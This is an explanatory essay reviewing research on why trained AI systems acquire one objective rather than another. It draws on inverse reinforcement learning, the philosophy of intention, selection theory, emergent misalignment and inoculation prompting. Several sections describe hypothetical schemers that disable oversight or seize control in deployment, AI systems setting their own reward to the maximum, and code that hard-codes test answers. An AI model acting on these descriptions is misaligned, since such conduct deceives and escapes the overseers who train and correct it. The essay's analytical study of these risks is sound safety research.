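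More recent work has extended these results without removing the ambiguity. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the analysis from finite environments to much more general state and action spaces, including continuous ones. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out a simple reward function that fits the behaviour of a *soft-optimal* agent, which maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied. The reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability with which the agent already takes it. An action that the agent takes 90% of the time has a reward of about −0.1, and one that it takes 10% of the time has a reward of about −2.3.

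In effect, this reward function records the agent's habits. A soft-optimal agent that pursued it would keep the same action probabilities even if its actions began to have different results, because no state would offer it a better future than any other. An agent with the original reward would adapt. Behaviour in a single environment can therefore fit a goal and a habit equally well. This is relevant to Hadshar's doubt about whether the agents in the goal misgeneralization experiments had goals. Changing what the actions lead to could distinguish a goal from a habit.

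Two reward functions can also have the same best policies but rank the others differently. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that two reward functions meet the stronger condition of ranking all policies the same way in a given environment if and only if they differ by positive rescaling, potential-based shaping and S′-redistribution. The paper also defines a family of distances between reward functions that are zero exactly when two functions rank all policies the same way. If the distance is small, pursuing one function never loses much reward under the other. For a developer, that guarantee may be more useful than exact equivalence, though it too holds only for the environment where the distance is measured.

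### Intending one thing but not its equivalent

A reward function assigns numbers and has no wording, so these theorems cannot distinguish two descriptions of one target. Philosophers who study intention do make such distinctions, since we can foresee a consequence of what we intend without intending it. In the standard example, someone goes to the dentist to have a tooth filled and knows that it will hurt, but does not intend to be in pain.

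Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, argue that a person can intend one thing and not another even when she knows that the two are equivalent, meaning that neither can be true without the other. Their main example is a patient with a severe dental disease who will certainly lose his teeth without treatment. The treatment reduces the chance of losing them to 50%. When he agrees to it, he intends to have a 50% chance of saving his teeth, but not a 50% chance of losing them.

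The patient knows that the two chances go together, so ignorance cannot explain the difference. Khaitovich and Özgün explain it by a *control constraint*: a person can intend something only if he believes he has control over it. The patient has control over the reduction in risk, because he can take or refuse the treatment, but he has no control over the fact that a 50% risk will remain.

Whether this explanation works depends on what control is. On an older view, which Khaitovich and Özgün trace to the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, an agent controls whatever his actions can force to happen. But an action that forces a 50% chance of saving the teeth also forces a 50% chance of losing them, so on this view the patient controls both or neither. The example needs a narrower view, such as Mikayla Kelley's, on which an agent controls an outcome only if his actions are central to explaining why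 it happens. The patient has any chance of keeping his teeth because of the treatment, but he may still lose them because of the disease. Khaitovich and Özgün mention this view as support but leave the theory of explanation aside.

They also construct a logic in which such intentions can differ. An agent intends a proposition if the proposition is true in every situation that satisfies the agent's intentions and bringing it about at least partly solves the problem the agent is trying to solve. They prove that an agent can intend a proposition without intending an equivalent one by describing a model with only one possible situation, in which p and q are both true. Bringing about p helps solve the agent's problem but bringing about q does not, so the agent intends only p.

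The proof shows that one can distinguish the two intentions without contradiction, but not that they would lead to different behaviour. The model contains no actions, and it stipulates which propositions bear on the agent's problem.

Suppose a second dentist offers the patient a treatment with an 80% chance of success. Someone who intended to have exactly a 50% chance of losing his teeth would refuse it, and so would someone who intended to have exactly a 50% chance of saving them, because the treatment changes both chances. The patient would accept, which confirms that he had neither intention.

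The offer does separate a patient who wants the best possible chance of keeping his teeth from one who wants the worst. But these aims are not equivalent even before the second dentist appears, since a patient who wanted to lose his teeth would have refused the original treatment. On a strict reading, then, the example shows a difference in how we describe and explain what the patient does, but no difference in what he would do.

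The wording could affect his behaviour through a framing effect, in which people choose differently depending on whether the same odds are presented as a gain or as a loss. Khaitovich and Özgün note that similar examples appear in research on these effects. A patient might agree if the dentist speaks of saving his teeth and refuse if she speaks of losing them. His answers to the two wordings would then be evidence of a real difference in behaviour, but the original example includes no such evidence.

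Two of their other examples are easier to connect to behaviour. In one, a citizen intends to pay her taxes and knows that the monarch always spends tax money on official ceremonies, but she does not intend her money to go on ceremonies. In the other, a station has two platforms, and a train leaves each platform every hour. Each train's number gives its platform and hour, so train (2;13) leaves from platform 2 at 13:00. A customer who knows only the number asks for a ticket for that train. The clerk intends to sell the ticket but does not think about the train's platform or departure time.

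The clerk's case challenges an earlier theory by Bob Beddor and Simon Goldstein, which represents a decision by dividing the possible situations into the agent's options. "A ticket for train (2;13)" and "a ticket for the 13:00 train from platform 2" cover the same situations, so under this theory the clerk cannot intend one without intending the other. But both this case and the citizen's depend on arrangements that could change or fail, and we can ask what the citizen and the clerk would do then.

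### How descriptions of one target come apart

The most familiar reason two descriptions lead to different behaviour is a change in the world. The citizen's two possible intentions lead to the same behaviour only while the monarch keeps to custom. If he starts spending the money on roads, a citizen who wants only to stay out of legal trouble will keep paying, but one who was paying for the sake of the ceremonies may protest or stop. The same thing happens when somebody moves the coin in CoinRun, or when the signal and the coin are separated in the three-feature example.

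Two objectives can diverge in this way if they match in training, or in everything the system has met so far, but differ in some possible situation. The system does not need to represent its target under any description or have a reason for pursuing it. For example, an agent trained to collect a coin can go past it simply out of a habit of moving right. If two objectives are necessarily equivalent, no change in the world can separate them, because they match in every possible situation.

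Two descriptions of the same thing can also lead a system to act differently without any change in the world, if the system doesn't know that they refer to the same thing. Venus is visible before sunrise for part of its cycle, when it is called the morning star, and after sunset for another part, when it is called the evening star. An agent asked to photograph the morning star goes out at dawn, and one asked to photograph the evening star goes out at dusk, but in the right months each returns with a picture of Venus. If the request for the morning star arrives while Venus is in the evening sky, an agent that doesn't know the two are the same will have to wait, perhaps for months, for a chance at dawn, while one that knows can go out that evening.

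Khaitovich and Özgün give a more everyday example of missing knowledge. A person may intend to eat a vegan diet but not intend to avoid cysteine, because she has never heard of it or doesn't know that it comes from animal products. She might buy a loaf whose label lists cysteine, while a better-informed vegan would put it back.

This route requires a difference in description, which belongs to the fourth degree of sameness, and a gap in the system's knowledge, but the target itself never has to differ. The morning star example is open to argument. If "the morning star" means whatever body people last see before sunrise, it could have been a different body from the evening star, and the ignorant agent is unsure which of two possible situations it is in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the work of the logician Ruth Barcan Marcus, who treated names as tags with no meaning beyond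 the things they label. If the two phrases are tags, they label one object in every possible situation, but an agent may still not know that they do.

The triangles avoid this complication because their two descriptions are necessarily equivalent, whether or not the system has worked this out. When two targets are necessarily equivalent, only a gap in knowledge can make behaviour diverge.

We can test whether ignorance explains the difference by telling the waiting agent that the morning star is the evening star and checking that it has understood. If its target is Venus, it should now go out at dusk. Differences caused by ignorance should also become rarer as systems learn more. If the agent accepts that the two are one planet and still insists on going out at dawn, ignorance no longer explains the difference, but the reason for the photograph may explain it.

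Two agents who know that the morning star is Venus might both set out at dawn to photograph it. One works for an astronomy teacher who needs a picture of the planet, and the other for a calendar publisher who needs a picture of the sky at daybreak. On a clear morning they might take the same photograph. If clouds spoil every dawn until Venus has left the morning sky, the teacher's agent can wait and photograph the planet when it reappears after sunset. The publisher's agent still needs a clear dawn, and may accept one without Venus.

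The ticket clerk is another example. If train (2;13), which leaves platform 2 at 13:00, is sold out, a clerk who was only matching the number will say that there are no tickets left. A clerk who wanted the customer to leave at 13:00 will offer train (1;13), and one who preferred platform 2 will suggest (2;14). All three would have sold the same ticket if it had been available. In Skalse and Abate's terms, they agree about the best option but order the others differently.

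After a plan fails in this way, agents diverge only if their rationales differ, which is again a difference of the fourth degree. The agents can share an immediate target, and even a description of it, and make the same choices in every situation in which the plan succeeds. But if each agent's objective includes its further purpose, the full objectives were never necessarily equivalent, because they select different actions once Venus has left the morning sky. A difference in rationale that can affect behavior is therefore also a difference in extension, over a set of situations that includes failures. If two rationales would lead to the same replacement after every possible failure, no failure can reveal which one a system has, and some philosophers would deny that there is any fact about which one it has.

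A plan can also become pointless while still being possible. In Langosco and colleagues' mazes, collecting every key no longer served a purpose once there were more keys than chests.

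## Why training yields one matching objective rather than another

Training selects by strengthening whatever in the agent produced the actions that scored well. Philosophers of biology have long debated whether natural selection can favour one trait over another when the two always occur together, and much of that debate applies to objectives that match throughout training.

### Selection of a trait and selection for it

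Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, illustrates the problem with a child's toy, a closed container of balls. Disks divide the container into levels, and the holes in each disk are smaller than those in the disk above. All the large balls are red, all the middle-sized ones yellow and all the small ones green. If somebody shakes the toy upside down, all the balls collect at one end. If they then turn it the right way up and shake it again, the red balls stay at the top, the yellow ones settle in the middle and the green ones reach the bottom.

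If the aim of the game is to reach the bottom, the toy selects both the small balls and the green balls, because they are the same balls. Sober says there is selection *of* both traits but selection *for* small size alone, since a ball's size causes it to fall through the holes and its colour has no effect. In biology, likewise, he says there is selection for a trait if having it causes organisms to reproduce more successfully, whereas selection of a trait requires only that the organisms with it do better on average. Evolution selected animals whose hearts pump blood and make thumping noises, but only the pumping helped them survive.

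Replacing one expression with another shows how these two notions differ. "The toy selected the green balls" stays true if "small" replaces "green", but "The balls reached the bottom because they were small" becomes false if "green" replaces "small". Sober (2008) argues in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* that "selection for" is an intensional context because it specifies which property caused the selection.

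Jerry Fodor argued in *Against Darwinism* that natural selection cannot favour one trait over another when both produce the same behaviour in the animal's environment. Suppose that all the small dark things in the air where some frogs live are flies. Frogs that snap at flies and frogs that snap at small dark things then eat the same meals and leave equally many offspring. According to Fodor, the claim that there was selection for snapping at flies is a claim about what would have happened elsewhere, for instance in a place where most of the dark things were pellets.

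Fodor could think of only two things that might make such a claim true. One is a selector with a goal. If Granny breeds zinnias to sell, she selects for market price and not for elaborate roots, even if the flowers with the best roots always fetch the best prices, because her goal is a good price. Natural selection has no such goal. The other is a law about which traits increase fitness, but Fodor held that no such laws exist, because whether a trait helps depends so heavily on a creature's circumstances.

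Sober answers that biologists do have generalisations of this kind. If a randomly mating population has more males than females, for example, there will be selection for producing daughters, provided sons and daughters take the same resources to raise. His more important reply is that selection for a trait is a matter of cause and effect. If whisky with ice makes you tipsy, you can find out which ingredient is responsible by trying each without the other. Biologists can do much the same with two genes that always occur together, by disabling one at a time.

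In a reply to critics in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accept that there is a fact about which of two matching traits causes fitness, and that scientists can discover it. They maintain only that the theory of natural selection cannot account for the difference. This concedes most of what matters here, because if one trait causes reproductive success and the other does not, then by Sober's definition there is already selection for the first, and the theory need not add anything.

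Sober's test also works on training, up to a point. CoinRun's code gives a reward when the agent gets the coin, which anyone can confirm by moving the coin. So getting the coin, rather than reaching the right-hand end, causes the reward. The programmers are in Granny's position, because they had the coin in mind. But their intention affects the agent only through the rewards, which fit both objectives on the training levels.

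Training, however, strengthens something in the agent, such as a tendency to move right. In the training levels, moving right brought the agent to the coin and so caused its reward, whereas the colour of the balls had no effect. By Sober's definition, there was therefore selection for the tendency to move right, just as there would have been selection for a tendency to approach coins in an agent that had one. Even when the causes of reward are definite, they can leave open which objective the agent represents, if it represents one.

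Philosophers ran into this problem when they tried to explain what mental states are about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes theories on which the content of a mental state depends on biological functions, where a function is usually whatever there was selection for. *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (Artiga 2011) examines a popular attempt to use this idea to say what a frog's state represents when the frog responds to flies, which look to it like dark things. According to this argument, frogs would not have evolved a system that responded to dark things if those things had been pellets, and they would have evolved one that responded to red triangles if flies had looked like red triangles. The state therefore is supposed to represent flies and not dark things.

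Artiga objects that Sober's distinction does not support claims like these. One problem is that the claim about red triangles concerns frogs with a different visual system, when the question was what the actual frogs represent. The same problem arises in CoinRun. An agent trained on levels with the coin in random places would probably have learned to look for it, given how much difference a few such levels made in Langosco and colleagues' experiments, but it would be a different agent from the one that ran past the coin.

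The argument also proves too much. Artiga reports Goode and Griffiths's objection that if flies had not improved frogs' fitness, frogs would have evolved to catch whatever did. By the same reasoning, the frog's state represents "something that increases fitness", and so does every other mental state that evolved by natural selection. Applied to training, the argument implies that every trained system has reward as its objective, whatever the task was. Some systems may well pursue reward, but this does not follow merely from rewards having shaped them.

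### The behavioral selection model

Getting the coin leads to a reward, which makes a system more likely to act the same way again. The system might pursue any step in this causal chain. Alex Mallen's *behavioral selection model* uses such chains to identify which motives training could favour. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, applies the model to several kinds of AI.

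The model deals in *cognitive patterns*, which are whatever it is in an AI's internal processing that drives its choice of actions. A causal graph shows what those actions can bring about. For an AI that is learning to write software, part of the graph might run as follows:

the program passes its tests → the AI receives reward → training strengthens the pattern → the pattern has influence in deployment → the pattern has long-term effects on the world

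In the model, a pattern's "fitness", by analogy with evolution, is how effectively the actions it drives in training cause it to have influence in deployment, when people use the AI for real work. The fittest patterns are the most likely to drive the AI's behaviour in deployment.

Three groups of patterns can score about as highly as possible. *Fitness-seekers* aim at influence in deployment for its own sake, or at something just before it in the chain, such as reward. *Schemers* seek influence as a means to a long-term goal later in the chain, which could be almost anything. *Kludges* combine cruder aims from earlier in the chain, such as making tests pass and telling users what they want to hear, which together happen to produce the behaviour that training favours most.

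Suppose the tests are flawed, so a program can get full marks by recognising the test cases and printing the expected answers. A fitness-seeker writes that program for the marks, a schemer writes it to get through training, and a kludge writes it because making tests pass is one of its aims. If one behaviour scores higher than any other, all three behave that way.

They can behave very differently in deployment. A schemer looks for ways to gain lasting power, for instance by disabling oversight or influencing the training of later models. A kludge is unlikely to pursue a strategy very different from those it used in training, because its aims suited the training tasks. It is less clear what a reward-seeking AI would do, because deployment may offer no reward. It might act as though it were still in training, in case it is, or the developers might continue training it during deployment. If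 it regarded the whole deployment as one long episode with a reward at the end, seizing control could become its best way of getting the reward.

Fitness-seekers also differ from one another. Suppose developers give an AI control over its own training in a sealed-off environment, tell it truthfully what they are doing, and watch whether it sets its reward to the maximum. An AI that wants reward in the current episode would do so if it believed them, even though they might then decide not to deploy it. An AI that wants influence in deployment would behave well in order to be deployed. In ordinary training, where higher reward brings more influence, it might be impossible to tell the two apart.

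A subtler difference concerns how much of an episode an AI cares about. Basic reinforcement learning strengthens the action at time t in proportion to its *return*, the discounted sum of the rewards from then on:

G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

Here r_t is the reward at time t and γ is the discount factor. If the only reward comes at the end of the episode and there is no discounting, every action's return equals that reward, so an AI that cares only about the return on its current action behaves just like one that cares about the reward for the episode. The two can behave differently if developers add a separate approval score to each action's return, because the first AI would then pursue the current action's score even if this made the rest of the episode go somewhat worse. Redwood Research suggests that the first AI might be safer, since it would be nearly impossible to take over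 the world in a single action.

The three main groups do about equally well in training, so selection on behaviour cannot determine which of them training produces. Redwood Research attributes the outcome to "implicit priors", meaning whatever else makes training more likely to produce one pattern than another. Fitness-seekers and schemers each have a single goal that applies in every situation, and training may favour such a goal because every task can strengthen it. But a schemer also needs to reason that it should seek fitness only while doing so serves its long-term goal. If training never draws on that reasoning, the reasoning may disappear, leaving an AI that seeks fitness for its own sake. This is plausible, but it assumes that the reasoning depends on a separate mechanism that training can weaken. A model that uses its general abilities to work out its strategy afresh each time might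 have no such mechanism.

Mallen has since clarified what the model leaves out. The most important omission is reflection, since an AI that thinks about its motives may change them, and Mallen allows that this might be the main cause of the motives AIs end up with. The model also ignores many of the concrete ways a motive can first arise, and it omits culture, which explains much of what humans want. Mallen expects AIs to influence one another's motives too, once they can stay coherent for longer, share memories and keep learning while in use. The model's predictions should therefore be most useful for AIs that have had little chance to reflect on their motives or influence one another's.

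### What breaks the tie

A learner's *inductive bias* is its tendency to learn some of the rules that fit its data rather than others. A small calculation shows how this bias can determine which of two objectives is learned when both earn the same reward.

Imagine a system that scores each moment of a CoinRun level by adding up two signals, one for the coin and one for the end wall, after multiplying each by a weight. In training the signals always appear together, and the system has to learn to give a score of 1 when they do. Suppose that the wall takes up more of the screen, so that its signal has a strength of 10 and the coin's has a strength of 1. The training data fit any weights that satisfy

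w_coin + 10 × w_wall = 1

A weight of 1 on the coin and 0 on the wall would give a system that values only the coin. But gradient descent, a standard learning method, changes each weight in proportion to the strength of its signal. The wall's signal is ten times as strong, so if both weights start at zero, the wall's weight grows ten times as fast as the coin's. Learning stops when the weights are about 0.01 for the coin and 0.099 for the wall, at which point the wall contributes 99% of the score.

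The resulting system would almost ignore a coin in the middle of a level, although no training example favoured the wall over the coin. The learned weights are also the smallest that fit the data, measured by the sum of their squares, so here the feature that is easier to learn also gives a simpler solution. Real networks are much more complicated, but they are biased in similar ways. For example, Langosco and colleagues' maze agent usually chose the yellow gem over the red line, which suggests that colour was easier for it to learn than shape.

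If the two signals are equally strong, both weights end up at 0.5, and the system values the coin and the wall equally. The AI researcher Nate Soares distinguishes a system that has acquired one wrong concept from a system like this, which has acquired a mixture of goals that together match the right concept in training. In his example, developers train an AI to make people happy. The AI might acquire a single concept that resembles happiness but also applies to people kept in cells and drugged with opiates. Or it might acquire no such concept and instead pursue several other things that happened to balance out in training so that people were happy. New conditions or greater abilities could then upset the balance.

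Soares thinks these problems need different solutions. If the AI has one wrong concept, the developers have to correct that concept, including in extreme cases that only a powerful AI could bring about. If it has a mixture of concepts, they have to get it to care about one in particular. He also warns against assuming that greater intelligence would solve the problem. A language model can already explain why drugging people is not what anyone means by making them happy, but this knowledge need not be connected to what the model pursues.

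The line between one concept and a mixture is blurred. We could describe the system with equal weights as having two objectives, or as having one, a high average of two signals. But the distinction matters in practice when the parts of a mixture conflict. An agent that cares only about the wall will go past a coin however near it is, while an agent that cares about both may make a short detour. By this test, the coin's slight influence on Langosco and colleagues' agent is a sign of a mixture, though Shah and colleagues found almost no such influence on theirs.

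### Narrow and general solutions in language models

Language models begin with *pretraining*, in which they learn to predict large amounts of text and pick up many concepts in the process. Developers can then fine-tune a model, training it further on a smaller set of examples. In *emergent misalignment*, fine-tuning on one kind of bad behaviour makes the model behave badly on subjects the examples didn't cover. Examples that contain only harmful medical advice fit both a narrow rule, "give bad medical advice", and a general one, "give bad advice".

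*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites 2025 work by Turner and colleagues and by Soligo and colleagues, which found that the effect occurs across model families and sizes. It occurs even with a single *rank-1 adapter*, which changes a grid of weights only by adding the product of one column of numbers and one row. For a 4,000 by 4,000 grid, this means learning 8,000 numbers instead of 16 million, so a very small change is enough to make a model misbehave in general.

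Turner, Soligo and colleagues also asked why models don't learn the narrow rule. They trained a model that did, by adding a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. Ordinary fine-tuning favoured the general solution because it fitted the training examples more closely and held up better when the researchers disturbed it.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for a solution that fit the training data equally well but was better aligned on other subjects. They found no convincing run that did both. This is compatible with the narrow solution that Turner, Soligo and colleagues found using a penalty, because a penalty changes what training rewards, while a new schedule changes only how training gets to a solution.

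Zhang and colleagues also recorded the models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, while the models read the test questions before fine-tuning. From these they could predict how well aligned the answers to particular questions would be after fine-tuning, even when the activations came from models that had only been pretrained. Some of what determines how a model will generalise is therefore already present when fine-tuning starts.

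Researchers do not yet agree on why narrow data have such broad effects, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, which points to problems of measurement. The measured amount of misalignment can change substantially if researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold, and a model that has become less capable may give bad advice by mistake. To separate these possibilities, the benchmark pairs each harmful training set with a harmless one and measures capability and coherence alongside eight kinds of misaligned behaviour.

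Surprising generalisation need not be harmful. In experiments on "weird generalization", Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for birds, and it began to answer unrelated questions as though it were living in the nineteenth century. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes a test for this behaviour with 81 questions. Some ask what year it is, while others are less direct, such as where somebody should go if they fall seriously ill. A model with the behaviour might mention telegraphs or horse-drawn carriages as part of the present day. The test also has a list of seven forbidden keywords, including "Victorian" and "industrial revolution", presumably so that the training data cannot give the behaviour away.

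For a pretrained model, "answer everything like someone from the nineteenth century" may be a simpler rule than "use old names for birds", though most people would judge the opposite. The model has already learned from old books how people of that period wrote, and shifting towards that style changes all the bird names at once. To change only the bird names, it would have to learn either a long list of replacements or the old style together with an exception for every other subject. The experiment shows that we cannot judge which rule is simpler for a model by asking which is shorter in English, although it does not prove the explanation given here.

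### Counting arguments

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith sets out an argument based on the number of goals that would perform well in training. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, such as reward itself or success at the assigned task. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, from curing diseases to filling the world with paperclips, because each gives it a reason to do well in training. More possible schemers than non-schemers would therefore earn high reward, so other things being equal we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith relies on a looser version of the argument, since he does not think training picks evenly from all these goals. In this version, the many ways of ending up with a schemer are a reason to take the possibility seriously until we know more.

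Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalise. Of the rules that fit any set of labelled photographs, far more classify new photographs at random than classify them correctly. Someone who counted the rules would therefore expect networks to memorise their training data and fail on everything else, but in practice networks often do well on new photographs.

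In the coin, end and signal example, 64 objectives fitted the training data. Six kinds of outcome never occurred in training, and each is a success under half of these objectives and a failure under the other half. If training were equally likely to produce any of the 64, the agent's objective would have a 1 in 64 chance of agreeing with "get the coin" about all six kinds, and about an 11% chance of agreeing about at least five. With more features, the chance of a close match would become negligible.

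Belrose and Pope are right that this is a reason to reject the assumption that training is equally likely to produce each goal. Krakovna and Kramar's figure of 80% for avoiding shutdown depends on that assumption. If training were six times as likely to produce a goal that favours shutdown as any one of its four counterparts, the chance of avoidance across those five goals would be only 40%.

Training may not produce the objective the developers wanted, because an unintended one, such as running to the right-hand end of the level, is also a simple rule that works well on new levels.

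The number of goals can still matter if some are more probable than others. Suppose that every extra bit needed to describe a goal halves its probability, that "get reward" takes 5 bits, and that each of 1,024 long-term goals takes 12. "Get reward" then has a weight of 1/32. Each long-term goal has a weight of only 1/4,096, but together they have a weight of 1/4, so schemers, which have these long-term goals, are eight times as likely as reward-seekers. If a schemer also needs 3 bits for the reasoning that connects its goal to training, the two are equally likely. If that reasoning takes 6 bits, reward-seekers are eight times as likely as schemers. Doubling the number of long-term goals would offset only one bit. Nobody knows how many bits the goals or the reasoning would take in a real network.

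## Experiments that keep the action and change the reason

Researchers can test whether the reason for an action affects what a model learns from it. They change the reason that the training data suggest, train a model on each version, and compare what the models do in new situations.

### The same code for a different purpose

Betley and colleagues made this kind of comparison in their 2025 study of emergent misalignment. In their main dataset, users ask for help with a Python program, and the assistant supplies code with unrequested security flaws and doesn't mention them. Models fine-tuned on these examples praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. A control dataset kept the assistant's answers the same but changed the users' messages to request insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on secure coding.

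The researchers then asked the models open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), neither the models trained on the teaching version nor those trained on secure code became broadly misaligned. The original study's explanation was that the request for teaching material accounts for the assistant's behaviour without implying malice.

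An objective selects a response to a request, and the requests in the two datasets differed, so the datasets are compatible with different goals. "Do what the user asks" fits the teaching version but conflicts with the original, where no user asked for flaws. The original instead fits "slip flaws past the user", which conflicts with the teaching version because the user there knows about the flaws. This difference in extension is enough to explain the result. The control shows that models can learn different things from identical outputs, but it doesn't show that two models with the same training behaviour had different rationales.

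In every experiment of this sort, researchers can vary the reason only by writing it into the request, the response, or something the model reads beforehand, because two datasets with the same requests and responses are the same dataset.

### Inoculation prompting

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) put the reason for the behaviour in the prompt, in two October papers both titled *Inoculation Prompting*. A developer starts with training examples that mix a useful behaviour with an unwanted one. The developer adds an instruction to each training prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour, leaves the responses unchanged, and fine-tunes as usual. The instruction is left out when people use the model.

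Tan and colleagues took short maths problems and rewrote all the answers in Spanish and in capital letters. After training on them, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, also answered questions on other subjects in Spanish and in capitals. When the researchers kept the same answers but added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts, the model later answered in English, often still in capitals. When they added "You always capitalize your responses" instead, it later answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

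The method also works on part of a dataset. After training on answers that were half in Spanish and half in French, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. Adding the Spanish instruction to only the Spanish half made it reliably answer in French. The instruction also had a side effect in GPT-4.1, weakening its habit of using capitals, but not in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B.

Tan and colleagues found that the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets: the insecure code, a set of answers that exploit flawed tests, and a set that merely expresses odd tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. The models still wrote insecure code without the instruction, so it had reduced the broad misalignment without preventing them from learning the narrow behavior.

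One of Wichers and colleagues' tests closely resembles CoinRun. They trained Llama 3 8B to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which every review that mentioned the ambience scored 3 or 4 and every other review scored 2 or less. In the test data the correlation was reversed, so a model that had learned to score reviews higher for mentioning ambience did badly. Telling the model during training to give higher scores to reviews that mentioned ambience recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading data, at least with the best wording.

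In another test, Wichers and colleagues trained Qwen 2 7B entirely on programs that pass one visible test by hard-coding its answer and fail on other inputs. They counted a program as correct if it also passed two hidden tests. With two of the four instructions they tried, each of which asked for this kind of cheating, the model wrote more correct programs after training than before. They think it learned the syntax and answer format from these examples without learning to cheat.

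Both groups tested whether any difference between the training prompt and the later prompt would have the same effect, and found that it did not. In the programming test, instructions unrelated to the trait, such as one against writing C#, did much worse. So did instructions in the review test that named food or shoe size instead of ambience. Tan and colleagues compared four prompts on the insecure-code data. The "malicious" prompt worked, and so did one stating that the model's code often has a subtle error. A meaningless marker did not work, and neither did a placebo that resembled the subtle-error prompt but did not mention errors.

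A prompt's meaning can come from earlier training. Tan and colleagues first taught a model that it speaks Spanish when told "You are Bob" and writes in capitals when told "You are Alice". They then fine-tuned it on capitalised Spanish answers. "You are Bob" blocked the Spanish about as well as the explicit instruction did, although it doesn't mention Spanish. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals.

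The wording of an inoculation prompt can matter even when its meaning is suitable. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which users proposed correct solutions to maths problems and the assistant praised them. This taught the model to agree with wrong solutions too. The prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked as an inoculation against this, but changing the first word to "Respond" made it much less effective.

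These controls establish that the content of the instruction matters, but that content need not be a reason. "You always speak in Spanish" gives no reason for speaking Spanish and only indicates what sort of answer will follow. Tan and colleagues suggest that the teaching purpose in Betley and colleagues' control works as a kind of inoculation. If so, it may have helped simply by making insecure code less surprising.

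### Explaining a trait away

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, make this idea precise. They start from a standard result about training that maximises a reward r while a penalty of strength β holds the model close to its starting point. If π₀(y | x) is the probability that the original model gives response y to input x, the best trained model, π\*, satisfies

π\*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β)

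Training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward. Now suppose the reward is built from scores for separate concepts, such as being helpful or being in Spanish, and that the concepts are statistically independent. With cᵢ(x, y) as the score for concept i, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log π\*(y | x) = log π₀(y | x) + (1/β) Σᵢ log cᵢ(x, y) + K(x)

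K(x) depends only on the input, so it doesn't affect which response is favoured. One of the concepts, u, is something the developers never meant to reward. An inoculation prompt P_u is an instruction that already makes responses more likely to the extent that they show u:

log π₀(y | x, P_u) − log π₀(y | x) ≈ λ log c_u(x, y)

where λ measures the strength of the prompt. In words, the prompt supplies some of the push towards u that training would otherwise have to supply. The examples still show u, but the model can attribute it to the temporary instruction, and what training adds is mostly the rest. This is what "explaining away" means here.

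Invented numbers illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose a model answers in Spanish 1% of the time and the training examples do so 99% of the time. In log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of Spanish divided by the chance of anything else), training has to raise the model from −4.6 to 4.6, an increase of 9.2. If an instruction to speak Spanish already raises the model to 95%, or 2.9, training only has to add about 1.7. If that increase carries over in full to prompts without the instruction, it raises them from −4.6 to −2.9, or a 5% chance of Spanish, compared with 99% after ordinary training. The instruction doesn't make capital letters more likely, so training has to supply the whole increase for those, and the model still uses them when the instruction is absent.

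On this account, a prompt that strongly produces the behaviour before training should inoculate well. Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each prompt produced the behaviour before training and how well it inoculated. The correlation between the two was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews, 0.69 for a dataset of rude online arguments, and 0.57 both for agreeing with users and for programming with the Mixtral model.

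Some results don't fit the formula. Before fine-tuning, none of the instructions got Qwen 2 to cheat on a program, so λ should have been close to zero and the instructions useless, yet all of them reduced cheating after training. Wichers and colleagues point out that Qwen 2 had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Perhaps it learned to follow them during the same fine-tuning, and the instruction began to explain the cheating partway through. In the maths test, three instructions produced plenty of agreement before training but inoculated poorly. The formula describes an important part of what happens, but developers can't yet use it to predict which prompt will work.

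### When the behaviour comes back

A model that speaks Spanish only when asked to has learned what its developers wanted. But inoculated behaviour also returns under prompts that don't ask for it. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You write secure code" could bring back broad misalignment in models inoculated on insecure code (their introduction gives the prompt as "You write insecure code"), and they did not know why.

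Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching-purpose control seven times and again found almost no misalignment in answers to the ordinary questions. They then put each question inside a message saying that the user was preparing materials for a class, and that the answer would contain no intentional errors. Now 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, compared with only 0.3% for GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model given the same training. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with either wording, so the message alone did not cause the misalignment. The teaching purpose had therefore not fully kept GPT-4.1 from learning to be misaligned more generally.

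They also inoculated GPT-4.1 with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt while training it on insecure code. The trained model gave misaligned answers again when they told it to be a maximally truth-seeking AI. The truth-seeking prompt did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

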